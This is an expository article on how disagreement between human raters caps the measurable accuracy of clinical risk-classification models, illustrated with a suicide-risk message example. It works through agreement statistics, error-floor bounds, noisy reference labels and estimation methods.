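# Inter-rater disagreement as a ceiling on achievable accuracy in clinical risk-classification models

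## Risk labels, agreement between raters, and how a model is scored

A clinical risk-classification model sorts people, or texts they have written, by the danger those people may be in. It takes in a message, a set of hospital notes or a record of past admissions and returns a category, such as "at risk of suicide", or a number that staff can turn into a category. Developers test the model by comparing its answers with labels that people, called raters, gave to the same cases. The label that counts as the right answer is called the reference label.

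Raters often disagree. If one trained clinician marks a message as at risk and another does not, no model can match both, so some of a model's measured error may come from the labels. The error floor is the lowest error rate any model could reach against a given kind of reference label, using the information it has. The ceiling is the best possible score, which for accuracy is one minus the error floor.

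### One message, from reading to score

Suppose someone writes to a text-based support service: "I'm so tired of being a problem for everybody. They'd all be fine without me." The service is building a test set of 100 messages and has told its raters to mark a message "at risk" if the writer shows signs of suicidal thinking. Rater A takes the second sentence as such a sign. Rater B takes it as exhaustion and marks the message "not at risk". When two or more raters label the same cases independently, as they do here, the process is called double annotation.

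The service wants a single label, so it asks a senior clinician to decide, a step known as adjudication. The senior clinician sides with rater A, and the message enters the test set as "at risk", with no record of the disagreement. A model later gives the message a score of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is below the developers' cut-off of 0.5, so the model's answer is "not at risk". Under the scoring rule, which defines what counts as correct, that answer is an error because it doesn't match the recorded label. It would have counted as correct if the service had kept rater B's label.

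A risk label may record one clinician's judgement. A model that matches such a label has predicted that clinician's judgement, including any mistakes in it.

It may instead be a consensus label, which a team makes from several judgements by vote, by discussion or with a statistical model. The share of raters who support the consensus varies a good deal from case to case. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, analysed a trial of a blood-infection (sepsis) test in which three outside experts each diagnosed 447 patients from their case reports. A majority agreed on a diagnosis for 410 patients but not for the other 37. All three experts agreed with one another and with the doctors at the patient's own hospital for only 290. A team can keep this information by using a soft label, which records the share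 of raters who chose each answer. For the invented message, counting only the first two raters, that share would be one half.

Using consensus labels also changes what a model has to match. In *What Users Cannot See*, a 2026 study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts agreed only weakly on one quality of the replies (a kappa of 0.40, on a scale explained below), while automated judges reached at least 0.63 against the experts' average. Averaging had removed some of the experts' individual variation, and the study warns against concluding that the automated judges were better than the experts.

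The label may instead record an event, such as a suicide attempt in the following year. Events are usually easier to record consistently than opinions. Marry L. McHugh's 2012 guide to agreement statistics gives survival among sepsis patients as an example of a variable on which data collectors will rarely differ. But whether an attempt occurs is a different question from what state of mind the writer of the message was in. The writer may be in real danger, get help and make no attempt, and rater A would not have been wrong about the writer's state of mind. Records also miss attempts that nobody reports. And two sentences may contain too little information to predict the coming year, however well anyone reads them.

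### Why raters disagree

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had labelled data. They sorted labelling problems by cause because the remedy depends on the cause. Retraining helps when a rater did not follow the instructions, but not when a message is too short to judge.

Rater B may have been tired and skimmed the second sentence, which would be a slip. Or both raters may have read carefully and noticed the same words, but B wants a plainer statement before marking anyone as at risk. The phrase "signs of suicidal thinking" allows both thresholds, and tighter instructions could bring them closer together. Missing information is harder to fix because the raters have only the text. A clinician on the telephone could ask what the writer meant and whether there had been an earlier attempt.

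Raters can also disagree about what matters clinically. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, interviewed three psychiatrists who had rated chatbot replies to invented users. One looked first for direct harm, another considered whether the reply would keep the person seeking help, and the third put most weight on cultural context and gave the strictest ratings for quality. All three had attended a 90-minute session meant to align their use of the scale.

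It is hard to say how common each cause is in clinical labelling, but Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) counted causes in another field. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, they assigned a main cause to each of 2,574 tweets on which raters had disagreed about offensiveness. They attributed 1,699 to the raters' own sensibilities and beliefs, 503 to ambiguous wording, 360 to missing information and 12 to carelessness. The last figure is low partly because the original project had screened out careless raters. The causes are also hard to tell apart. About 40% of the tweets had more than one, and a second linguist who sorted a sample agreed only moderately with the first. The proportions may not hold for suicide risk, which is very different from offensiveness in tweets, but the count is a reason to doubt that disagreement is mostly due to carelessness.

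Whether collecting more labels will help depends on why raters disagree. Slips average out because they are more or less random. If each rater independently slips on one message in ten, a majority vote of three raters is wrong on 2.8% of messages, and a majority vote of five is wrong on 0.9%.

Differences in threshold average out only if the raters change. A large panel drawn from many clinicians will average close to the profession's typical threshold, but a panel of three with two strict members stays strict however many messages it labels. When information is missing, a hundred raters might split 55 to 45 on the invented message. That split would be a good measure of how doubtful the message is, but it would not reveal what the writer meant.

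Averaging does not usefully resolve differences in clinical views. Jafari and colleagues object that the mean of their psychiatrists' ratings matches no psychiatrist's actual judgement. Arguably, a service needs a single policy and the majority view is a defensible one, but if 40% of clinicians reject that view, a bigger panel makes the majority label more stable without reducing the disagreement.

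Klaus Krippendorff distinguished two kinds of disagreement between raters. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) summarises them as random variation, which is unavoidable in human labelling, and systematic disagreement, which depends on features of the material or the raters. One way to separate the two is to show a rater the same message again some weeks later, since raters usually repeat a label they firmly believe is right but seldom repeat an accidental error. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported such a check.

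Agreement between raters does not prove that a label is right. Raters with the same training can make the same mistake. McHugh and colleagues give the example of clinicians who can see their colleagues' earlier diagnoses and drift towards them, which produces agreement without new evidence.

### Measuring agreement

Say the two raters have now labelled all 100 messages, and that the service picked the messages so that about half would look worrying.

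| | Rater B: at risk | Rater B: not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: at risk | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Rater A: not at risk | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of cases to which both raters give the same label. Here it is (35 + 45)/100, or 80%, so the disagreement rate, d, is 20%.

Two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

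κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement rate and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Rater A marks 50% of messages as at risk and rater B marks 40%. If they chose independently, both would say "at risk" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the messages and "not at risk" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. So Pe is 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. On a widely used verbal scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", but McHugh, in the 2012 guide, treats anything under 0.60 as inadequate for health research.

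Now suppose the service takes 100 messages as they arrive, few of which are worrying. The raters disagree on the same number of messages as before, and in the same directions.

| | Rater B: at risk | Rater B: not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: at risk | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Rater A: not at risk | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The agreement rate is still 80%. Chance agreement has risen to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, because two people who say "not at risk" most of the time will often agree by chance. Kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23.

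In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) give examples in which raters agree on 85% of cases, but kappa is 0.70 when the two categories are about equally common and 0.32 when one of them dominates. In their most lopsided example, the raters agree on 90 of 100 cases and kappa is slightly below zero.

Statisticians dispute how to interpret this. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* criticises Pe for treating raters as if they were always guessing. Two experts who correctly recognise that most messages are harmless therefore lose credit for their skill. The criticism is fair, but the low kappa in the second table also reflects real disagreement. Of the 25 messages that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only 5. The raters agree well about who is safe but poorly about who is in danger, and the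 agreement rate alone hides this, so it makes sense to report both figures. The agreement rate is the more natural one to compare with accuracy, because neither is corrected for chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were pooled and reassigned at random. For the two tables above, it is 0.60 and 0.22, close to kappa. Its advantage is that it can handle more than two raters, missing data, and ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. It can also fall below zero, for instance when one rater nearly always answers 4 and another nearly always answers 2.

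For numerical ratings, such as risk on a scale from 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here, the variance of interest comes from real differences between cases, and the total also includes variance from the raters and random error. Suppose rater A scores four messages 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The version of the ICC that measures consistency is 1, because rater A is exactly one point higher on every message. The version for absolute agreement counts that gap as unwanted variance and comes to 0.77. If the service calls back everyone who scores 4 or more, rater A's scores lead to two calls and rater B's to one.

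Jafari and colleagues follow the conventions that an ICC below 0.40 is poor, an ICC of 0.75 or more is excellent, and an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. These cutoffs are rules of thumb and aren't derived mathematically.

### Scoring a model

The usual performance measures come from the same kind of two-by-two table, with the model replacing one rater and the reference labels replacing the other. The table below defines these measures and shows how they behave when rater B is treated as the model and rater A's labels as the reference, first for the selected messages and then for the messages as they arrived.

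| Measure | Definition | Selected messages | Messages as they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases with the correct answer | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | Share of at-risk cases that the model flags | 70% | 25% |
| Specificity | Share of not-at-risk cases that the model leaves unflagged | 90% | 94% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that are at risk | 88% | 50% |
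| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| AUC | Chance that a random at-risk case scores higher than a random not-at-risk case | needs graded scores | needs graded scores |

Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, point out that accuracy, positive predictive value and F1 depend on how common positive cases are, while sensitivity, specificity and AUC in principle do not. Among the messages as they arrived, the raters disagreed on a far larger share of those that rater A flagged, and this, rather than prevalence, is why sensitivity fell here from 70% to 25%. A useless model can also have high accuracy. A program that never flagged anyone would score 80% against rater A's labels on the messages as they arrived, the same as rater B.

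If two competent clinicians agree on 80% of cases, each scores 80% when the other's labels serve as the answer key. A model with the same score might be as good as either clinician or might be worthless. McHugh's guide equates 80% agreement with 20% wrong data, which is too simple, because one of two disagreeing raters may be right and two agreeing raters may both be wrong. It is also unsafe to treat the agreement rate as the ceiling on a model's accuracy. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, could find no authoritative source for this common assumption.

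A small share of wrong labels can make a test look less accurate than it is. McHugh and colleagues simulated a perfect diagnostic test and measured it against reference labels that were wrong for 5% of patients. If approval required 99% sensitivity, the perfect test would have a more than 99.999% chance of failing. In the sepsis trial, the real test had an AUC of 0.887 on the 290 patients whose diagnosis nobody disputed and 0.818 on all 447, when every patient had to be given a diagnosis. Disputed patients may be harder to test, so the fall alone doesn't show that label errors were responsible. But when the researchers added random label errors to the 290 undisputed cases, at the rate they had estimated for the whole trial, the AUC dropped to 0.815, close to the 0.818 for all patients.

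A suicide-risk model raises the same problem, usually with less certain labels. When it scores 80%, it is unclear how much of the remaining 20% is due to the labels.

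## The lowest error that rater disagreement allows

The scoring rule determines how much of a model's error comes from its labels. In the earlier example, raters A and B disagreed on 20 of 100 messages, so d is 20%. If the service scores a model against both raters and averages the results, the highest possible accuracy is 90%. If it scores the model against a new rater from the same pool, the maximum is between 80% and 88.7%.

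### Scoring against two raters' recorded labels

If raters A and B agree on 80 of 100 messages, a model can match both raters on those 80. It can match only one of them on each of the other 20, so it scores at most half a point for each. Its maximum score is 80 + 10 = 90 out of 100. In general, the maximum accuracy is 1 − d/2, where d is the fraction of messages on which the raters disagree.

This argument assumes nothing about the raters, so it holds even if one of them is careless. In 1996, Padhraic Smyth worked out a version for any number of raters. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski, 2013) applies it to images that several people have marked. The minimum error is the share of raters who chose the less popular label in each case, averaged over all cases. No set of answers, including the true ones,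 can have a lower average error against the raters, so the raters' own average error rate must be at least this high. Smyth suggested that this minimum should be no more than 10% in experimental data, which is the level reached when two raters disagree on 20% of cases.

A model may not be able to reach a ceiling of 90%. Someone who copied rater A's labels would score 100% against A and 80% against B, which averages 90%, but a real model has to predict the labels without seeing them.

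### Scoring against a rater chosen at random

In many datasets the reference label comes from whichever rater got the case, so the model has to predict the label of a rater drawn at random. Suppose 60% of the service's raters would mark the message about being "a problem for everybody" as at risk. A model that answers "at risk" has a 40% chance of being wrong, and one that answers "not at risk" has a 60% chance, so the lowest possible error on this message is 40%.

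The error floor, which statisticians call the Bayes error, is the average of this figure over all messages. *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) calculates it as the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability that a random rater labels a message "at risk". For more than two labels, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) averages one minus the probability of the most likely label.

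Nobody observes p directly, but the disagreement rate puts limits on the floor. If two raters from the same pool label a message independently, the chance that they disagree is 2p(1 − p). Write r for the smaller of p and 1 − p, and F for the floor. Then:

F = average of r

d = average of 2r(1 − r)

Since r is never more than one half, 2r(1 − r) is never less than r, so F cannot exceed d. For the other limit, the average of r² is at least the square of the average of r, which means that d ≤ 2F(1 − F). Solving for F gives:

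(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 ≤ F ≤ d

With d at 20%, the floor is between 11.3% and 20%.

Both extremes can happen when two raters disagree on 20% of messages. If every message splits the pool 88.7 to 11.3, the lowest possible error is 11.3%. If the pool is unanimous on 60% of messages and evenly split on the other 40%, a model can only guess on the even splits, and the lowest possible error is 20%. The same amount of disagreement therefore raises the minimum error more when it is concentrated in fewer messages. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, and doing so usually takes more than two labels per message.

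| Disagreement rate d | Ceiling against two raters' recorded labels | Ceiling against a random rater from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% to 94.7% |
| 20% | 90% | 80% to 88.7% |
| 30% | 85% | 70% to 81.6% |
| 40% | 80% | 60% to 72.4% |

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved this inequality in 1967 while studying the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new case the label of the most similar case already on file. With unlimited examples, the most similar case is practically identical to the new one, so its label is like a second rater's label for the same case. The rule's error rate is then the average of 2p(1 − p), which is d. Cover and Hart showed that this is at most 2F(1 − F), or less than twice the lowest possible error. Their proof needed some conditions on the data. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives a short proof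 without them. Cover and Hart used the inequality to compare their rule with the best classifier, but it also gives a lower bound on the best classifier's error when the disagreement rate is known.

The agreement rate between raters is therefore a minimum for the best possible model's accuracy, though people often treat it as a maximum. The best model gives the most common label for each message, which matches a random rater at least as often as a second random rater would. On the message that 60% of raters would flag, two raters agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, but a model that answers "at risk" matches a random rater 60% of the time. The minimum also holds with more than two labels. It applies only to the best possible model, and any particular model may be far worse.

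The limits assume that the raters are interchangeable, so any label could have come from anyone in the pool. If A and B were the whole pool and would always repeat their own labels, the pool would split evenly on the 20 disputed messages and agree on the rest. The lowest possible error would then be 10%, which is below the formula's 11.3% and matches the 90% accuracy ceiling for recorded labels.

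### When raters and models have different information

The best achievable accuracy can fall below the agreement rate if the raters have information that the model lacks. Suppose the raters listen to recorded calls, while the model is given only transcripts. Many callers say "I'm fine, really", and the raters can always tell from the voice which of them to mark as at risk. The raters agree on every call, so d is zero. If they mark half of these callers as at risk and the transcripts are identical, no model can exceed 50% accuracy on them.

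The opposite mismatch can make the floor look too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The original labels came largely from the search terms that had found the full-sized pictures. Other researchers later collected about 50 labels per picture from new raters, who saw the versions shrunk to 32 pixels on each side. In a two-class version of the task, the floor calculated from the new labels was higher than an actual model's error rate of 0.05%.

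No model can beat a true error floor on average. This model's developers had tested it against the original labels, so the new raters' uncertainty about tiny images did not limit its score. A suicide-risk service could set a false ceiling in the same way if it measured disagreement among raters who saw only single messages, but tested its model against labels from clinicians who had the full record.

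### Scoring against a majority vote or a soft label

Using a consensus label changes the ceiling even if the messages, the pool of raters and the model stay the same. When 60% of the pool would flag a message, a majority vote of three random raters flags it 64.8% of the time. With five raters the figure is 68.3%, and with 101 it is about 98%. The measured accuracy of a model that answers "at risk" therefore rises as the panel grows, although 40% of the pool still disagrees with that answer.

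Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, use this example to argue against majority votes in many settings. They also prove that scoring two models against a majority vote can reverse their ranking. Suppose 40% of the raters would flag each of 55 messages, and 90% would flag each of another 45. A program that flags everything matches a random rater 62.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a program that flags nothing. Against the majority vote of a very large panel, the first program scores 45% and the second scores 55%.

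They recommend scoring the model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores if the raters' disagreements are valid differences of opinion, or if a mistake on an obvious case is worse than a mistake on a borderline one. For example, a hospital may face more legal risk for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than for missing a less obvious one, even though the harm to the patient is the same.

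The advice does not cover tasks where there is a true answer, nobody can check it, and every mistake does equal harm. Resnick and colleagues find no justified best practice for such tasks, but consider them uncommon. Detecting suicidal thinking in a message may be such a task. The writer either is or is not thinking about suicide, the service often cannot find out which, and missing a message that is hard to interpret may be as dangerous for the writer as missing a clear one.

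A service can also keep the soft label and have the model output a probability. Inoshita treats this as a separate scoring rule with its own limit. A common penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each rater's choice, averaged over raters. On the message that splits the pool 60 to 40, a model that outputs 60% gets the lowest possible penalty, 0.97 bits. A model that outputs 90% gets 1.42 bits, although both models would be equally accurate with a cut-off of 0.5. The lowest possible penalty is zero only when the raters are unanimous.

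### Scoring against raters who can miss a true answer

So far the model's task has been to predict what raters say. If each message has a true answer, the ceiling also shows how far the labels understate a model's real accuracy. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* assumes that true answers exist and points out that when two labels conflict, at least one must be wrong.

Let each rater be wrong on a share e of messages, independently of the other raters and equally often for both labels. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so:

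d = 2e(1 − e)

If d is 20% and raters are right more often than wrong, e is 11.3%. This equals the lower limit on the floor, because under these assumptions the pool of raters splits 88.7% to 11.3% on every message.

A model that always gives the true answer will match a rater only when the rater is right, so it scores 88.7%. A less accurate model also gets some credit for being wrong on the same message as the rater. If the model's true accuracy is a and its errors are independent of the rater's, its expected score is:

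a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A model that is truly 95% accurate scores about 84.9%. A model as accurate as the raters, at 88.7%, scores 80%, which is the raters' agreement rate. Each percentage point of true accuracy adds 0.77 points to the score, so differences between models look smaller than they are.

Label errors also make the test less precise. Even if the service knew e exactly and corrected for it, it would need about 4.5 times as many messages to measure the 95% accurate model as precisely as it could with perfect labels.

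*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) makes a weaker assumption, that when one rater is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Raters agree whenever both are right, so this product can't exceed the agreement rate. If two equally accurate raters agree on 80% of messages, each is at most √0.80 ≈ 89.4% accurate. They could be much less accurate, because raters who make the same mistakes also agree.

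### When mistakes are shared

A majority of three raters is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. If each rater errs independently with probability e, this happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³. When e is 11.3%, the majority label is wrong on about 3.5% of messages, so a perfect model would score 96.5% against the majority label, compared with 88.7% against a single rater's labels.

But some messages may mislead every rater, for instance when a writer hides despair behind a joke. Suppose 5% of messages do this, and raters make independent errors on 12% of the others. The disagreement rate is still 20%, but a single rater is now wrong on 16.4% of messages, a majority vote of three raters on 8.8%, and even a very large panel on 5%.

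Shared mistakes can also make a worse model score higher than a better one. In this example, a perfect model scores 83.6% against a randomly chosen rater, while a model that repeats the raters' mistake on the misleading messages and is right on all the others scores 88.6%. A model trained on labels from the same clinicians could well learn their mistakes, which would raise its test score.

This makes it risky to infer true accuracy from a measured score. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, 90% of the labels are correct. A perfect model scores 90%, but so does a model with a true accuracy of 80% if it matches every wrong label and makes its own errors on another 10% of cases. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error when its mistakes may be related to the labeller's. For two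 labels, a simple upper bound is the sum of the measured error rate and the label error rate, and a simple lower bound is the difference between them. If labels are wrong on 11.3% of messages and a model scores 80%, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 68.7% to 91.3%. Assuming that the model's mistakes are independent of the labeller's gives a single estimate of 88.7%.

Xu and colleagues give a condition under which a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its measured score. With two labels, the model has to be right in more than half of the cases where the reference label is wrong. The 80% accurate model in Resnick's example is never right in those cases, so its measured score of 90% is too high.

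*Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, an early study by Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues, found that treating doubtful labels as certain can make both people and software look more accurate than they are. Four geologists marked possible volcanoes on four radar images, producing 269 candidates. The researchers first scored the geologists and a detection program against a list drawn up jointly by two scientists, counting every item on it as a definite volcano. They then used a statistical model to estimate the probability that each candidate was real, and scored everyone again. Performance looked worse the second time, and the program's fell more than the geologists' when false alarms were low. The two tests used different reference lists, so the drop does not measure the effect of shared mistakes alone, but it shows that allowing for uncertain labels does not always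 improve a model's score.

### When few people are at risk

Accuracy greatly understates the effect of label errors when risk is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are truly at risk, and a rater has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On average, the rater correctly flags 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 47.5 of the other 950. The table compares these labels with a perfect model's predictions.

| | Rater: at risk | Rater: not at risk | Total |
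|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model: at risk | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Perfect model: not at risk | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

The model flags everyone who is at risk, so its true sensitivity is 100%. But it flags 45 of the 92.5 people labelled "at risk", so its apparent sensitivity is about 49%. Its apparent accuracy is 94.8% and its apparent specificity is 99.4%, so a reader would probably conclude that the model flags too few people. When the reference labels may be wrong, McHugh and colleagues call apparent sensitivity "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity".

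The perfect model's apparent sensitivity is low mainly because the rater's false alarms outnumber the true cases, even though the rater has good specificity. If 500 of the 1,000 people were at risk, the same rater's labels would give the model an apparent sensitivity of 94.7%.

Agreement statistics would give only a partial warning. Two such raters with independent errors would agree on 90% of people, with a kappa of 0.41. If the service took the low sensitivity at face value and lowered the model's cut-off, none of the additional people it flagged would be at risk.

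A majority vote of three raters would raise the perfect model's apparent sensitivity to about 88%, again provided that the raters' errors are independent. The vote would correctly flag 48.6 of the 50 people and wrongly flag about 6.9 of the others.

### Graded risk scores

Some services rate risk on a scale and measure how well a model's scores correlate with the raters'. Charles Spearman published the equivalent limit for correlations in 1904:

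observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of labels × reliability of model scores)

Reliability, as measured by the ICC, is the share of variance in the labels that comes from real differences between cases. A model that reproduces those differences exactly has the highest possible correlation with the labels. Its own reliability is 1, so that correlation is the square root of the labels' reliability. If the labels' reliability is 0.77, the highest possible correlation is about 0.88. A model whose scores contain no random error and correlate at 0.80 with the real differences would correlate at 0.70 with the labels.

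If two raters' scores each have a reliability of 0.77, the scores will correlate at only 0.77, because both contain error. As with the agreement rate, a model can match a rater more closely than another rater does. Averaging the scores of three raters with independent errors raises the reliability of the label to 0.91 and the cap on a model's correlation with it to 0.95.

The reliability figure must match the accuracy measure. In the earlier example of four messages, the ICC for absolute agreement was also 0.77, but only because rater A scored every message one point higher than rater B did. A constant gap does not lower a correlation, so Spearman's formula would not cap a model's correlation at 0.88 in that example.

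### What "irreducible" error means

Researchers often describe the error floor as irreducible, which is true as long as the task stays exactly the same. Ishida and colleagues write that trying to improve a model that has reached the floor is meaningless, and that the floor tends to be higher for medical images because even specialists can disagree about the right label. But Inoshita ties the floor to a particular group of raters, their instructions, the context in which they label and the labels they can choose from. It also depends on the scoring rule and, as the transcripts showed, on what information the model receives.

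A service can change most of these. It could let the raters and the model read the writer's earlier messages, which might settle some of the doubtful cases. It could also add a third label for messages that need a follow-up call, though raters might then disagree about when to use it.

The service could also rewrite its instructions. Suppose the raters disagreed on 12 of the 20 disputed messages only because rater B required a plain statement of suicidal thinking. If new instructions required one and both raters followed them, d would fall from 20% to 8%, and the ceiling against their recorded labels would rise from 90% to 96%. The ceiling would rise even if the new threshold were clinically wrong and the service now missed people in danger.

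## Estimating the error floor from cases labelled twice

A service can estimate its error floor by having two raters label the same sample of messages. The calculation is simple, but the result depends on how the service draws the sample, how many raters label each message and what the service assumes about the raters' mistakes.

### From a sample to a ceiling

The sample should be a random draw from the messages the model will classify, with at most one message per person, because messages from the same person tend to be similarly easy or hard to label. Two raters then label every message without seeing each other's labels, any earlier label or the model's answer. A rater who can see the model's answer may lean towards it, which raises the model's score. If both raters do this, the disagreement rate also falls.

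Suppose the raters disagree on 40 of 200 messages. The disagreement rate d is 20%, but another 200 messages would give a slightly different figure. Wilson's interval, a common 95% interval for a proportion, is:

(d + z²/2n ± z√(d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of messages and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 15% to 26%. The service then chooses its scoring rule and uses the earlier formulas to convert both ends of the interval.

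| Scoring rule | Ceiling if d is 15% | Ceiling if d is 20% | Ceiling if d is 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters' recorded labels, averaged | 92.5% | 90% | 87% |
| A random rater from the same pool | 85% to 91.8% | 80% to 88.7% | 74% to 84.6% |
| One rater, if a true answer exists and raters err independently and equally often | 91.8% | 88.7% | 84.6% |

The last row gives the expected score of a model that is always right. The interval in the first row matters only if the service wants a ceiling for other messages. If the service tests the model on these same 200 messages, d is exact and so is the ceiling of 90%.

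Under the second rule, the ceiling could be anywhere from 74% to 91.8%. A model with a true score of 86% might be at the ceiling or almost six points below it. Labelling 800 messages instead of 200 would narrow the interval for d to between 17% and 23%, but the ceiling could still be anywhere from 77% to 90%. Most of that range comes from not knowing whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few messages.

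More raters per message can help with this, but adding a third rater is not enough to show the difference in a simple count. The two extremes from the previous section were an 88.7 to 11.3 split on every message and an even split on 40% of messages. In both cases, three raters would not all agree on 30% of messages. Four raters would divide two against two on 6% of messages in the first case and 15% in the second.

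The interval also does not account for the choice of raters. If A and B label every message, d applies only to that pair. To get a figure for the whole group, a service with thirty raters should assign a new random pair to each message.

When risk is rare, a service may prefer to label extra messages that look worrying, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose a keyword filter flags 10% of incoming messages, and the raters label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. They disagree on 35 of the flagged messages and 5 of the others, which is again 40 in 200. But the disagreement rate for all incoming messages is 0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 5%, or 8%.

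None of these calculations can detect a mistake that both raters make, such as missing a writer who hides despair behind a joke. When raters share such mistakes, the first two rows of the table still give correct limits on how well a model can match the raters, but the last row overstates the labels' accuracy.

### Averaging the smaller label share

When many raters label each message, a service can estimate the floor for a random rater directly. Ishida and colleagues take the share of raters who chose the less popular label for each message, then average those shares. If 50 raters split 45 to 5 on one message and 30 to 20 on another, the smaller shares are 10% and 40%, and the estimate is 25%.

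If the shares are exact, each sampled message gives one random draw of the smaller label share. The floor is the average of that share over all messages, so the sample mean is an unbiased estimate of it. Since every draw lies between 0 and one half, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ)/8n) of the floor with probability at least 1 − δ. For 200 messages and 95% confidence, this margin is 4.8 percentage points. The calculation uses only the label counts, so a hospital could share those and keep its patients' notes private.

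In practice the shares come from a limited number of raters, and Ishida and colleagues prove that the estimate is then generally biased. It is too low on average because a few raters can agree by chance on a message that divides the whole pool. If a message splits the pool 60 to 40, the true smaller share is 40%. Two raters agree on that message 52% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and disagree 48% of the time, which gives an estimate of 50%. The average estimate is 24%.

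| Raters per message | Average estimate for a 60–40 message |
|---|---|
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 50 | 39.5% |

With two raters, the estimator always returns d/2, which is 10% for the 200 messages. That is correct for scoring against the same two raters' recorded labels but too low for scoring against a new rater, because the floor for interchangeable raters with a d of 20% must be above 10%. Adding a third rater does not change the expected result.

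Ishida and colleagues remove the bias by also using the label that most of the pool would choose for each case. The service can then count how often raters depart from that label, and even one rater per message gives an unbiased estimate. But a service that knew the majority label for each message would probably already have many labels per message. Without that knowledge, the bias shrinks as raters are added, but the proven limit on it is loose. For 200 messages and 50 raters, the limit is 35 percentage points, far more than the actual bias in the table.

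Ishida and colleagues also show how to compare a model fairly with the floor. They collected several labels for each test picture in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and scored a model against labels drawn at random from the same raters. The model's error was 3.85%, and the estimated floor was 3.48%. The small gap is informative because both figures came from the same labels, although too few raters would make the estimated floor too low.

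If raters share a bias, the estimate is misleading, and adding more raters cannot fix it. For example, if everyone misreads a joke in a message, the share of raters who chose the less common label is zero, so the message appears easy to classify.

### How much the choice of estimator matters

Many datasets have about three raters per item. In August 2026, Inoshita measured how much the estimated error floor changes with the estimation method at that number of raters. The main dataset, GoEmotions, has 57,828 texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 raters each. Others covered offensiveness, irony and emotion. None of the datasets concerned clinical risk.

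Three labels give little information about how annotators divide on a text. With two possible answers, a text that splits the pool 90 to 10 looks unanimous 73% of the time, and one that splits it 60 to 40 looks unanimous 28% of the time. Inoshita therefore reports a range between two estimators. The plug-in estimate, at the low end, uses the observed label shares unadjusted, as Ishida's does. The NSB estimate, at the high end, allows for disagreement that would not show up in so few labels. An empirical Bayes estimate falls between them. It uses the whole dataset to estimate how common near-unanimous and divided texts are, then adjusts each text's shares accordingly.

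In simulations with a true floor of 26.1%, the plug-in estimate was 7.2 points too low with three raters and 4.4 points too low with five. The NSB estimate was 6.4 and 4.0 points too high, respectively. The range between the two estimates contained the true floor in all 100 simulated datasets. The empirical Bayes estimate was almost exactly right on average, but the simulated data came from the family of distributions that the method assumes, so it could be less accurate on real data.

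On GoEmotions, with emotions sorted into seven groups, the estimated error floor was 25.8% by the plug-in method and 39.1% by NSB. A publicly available classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, so about a third of its errors were avoidable according to the plug-in estimate and none were according to the NSB estimate.

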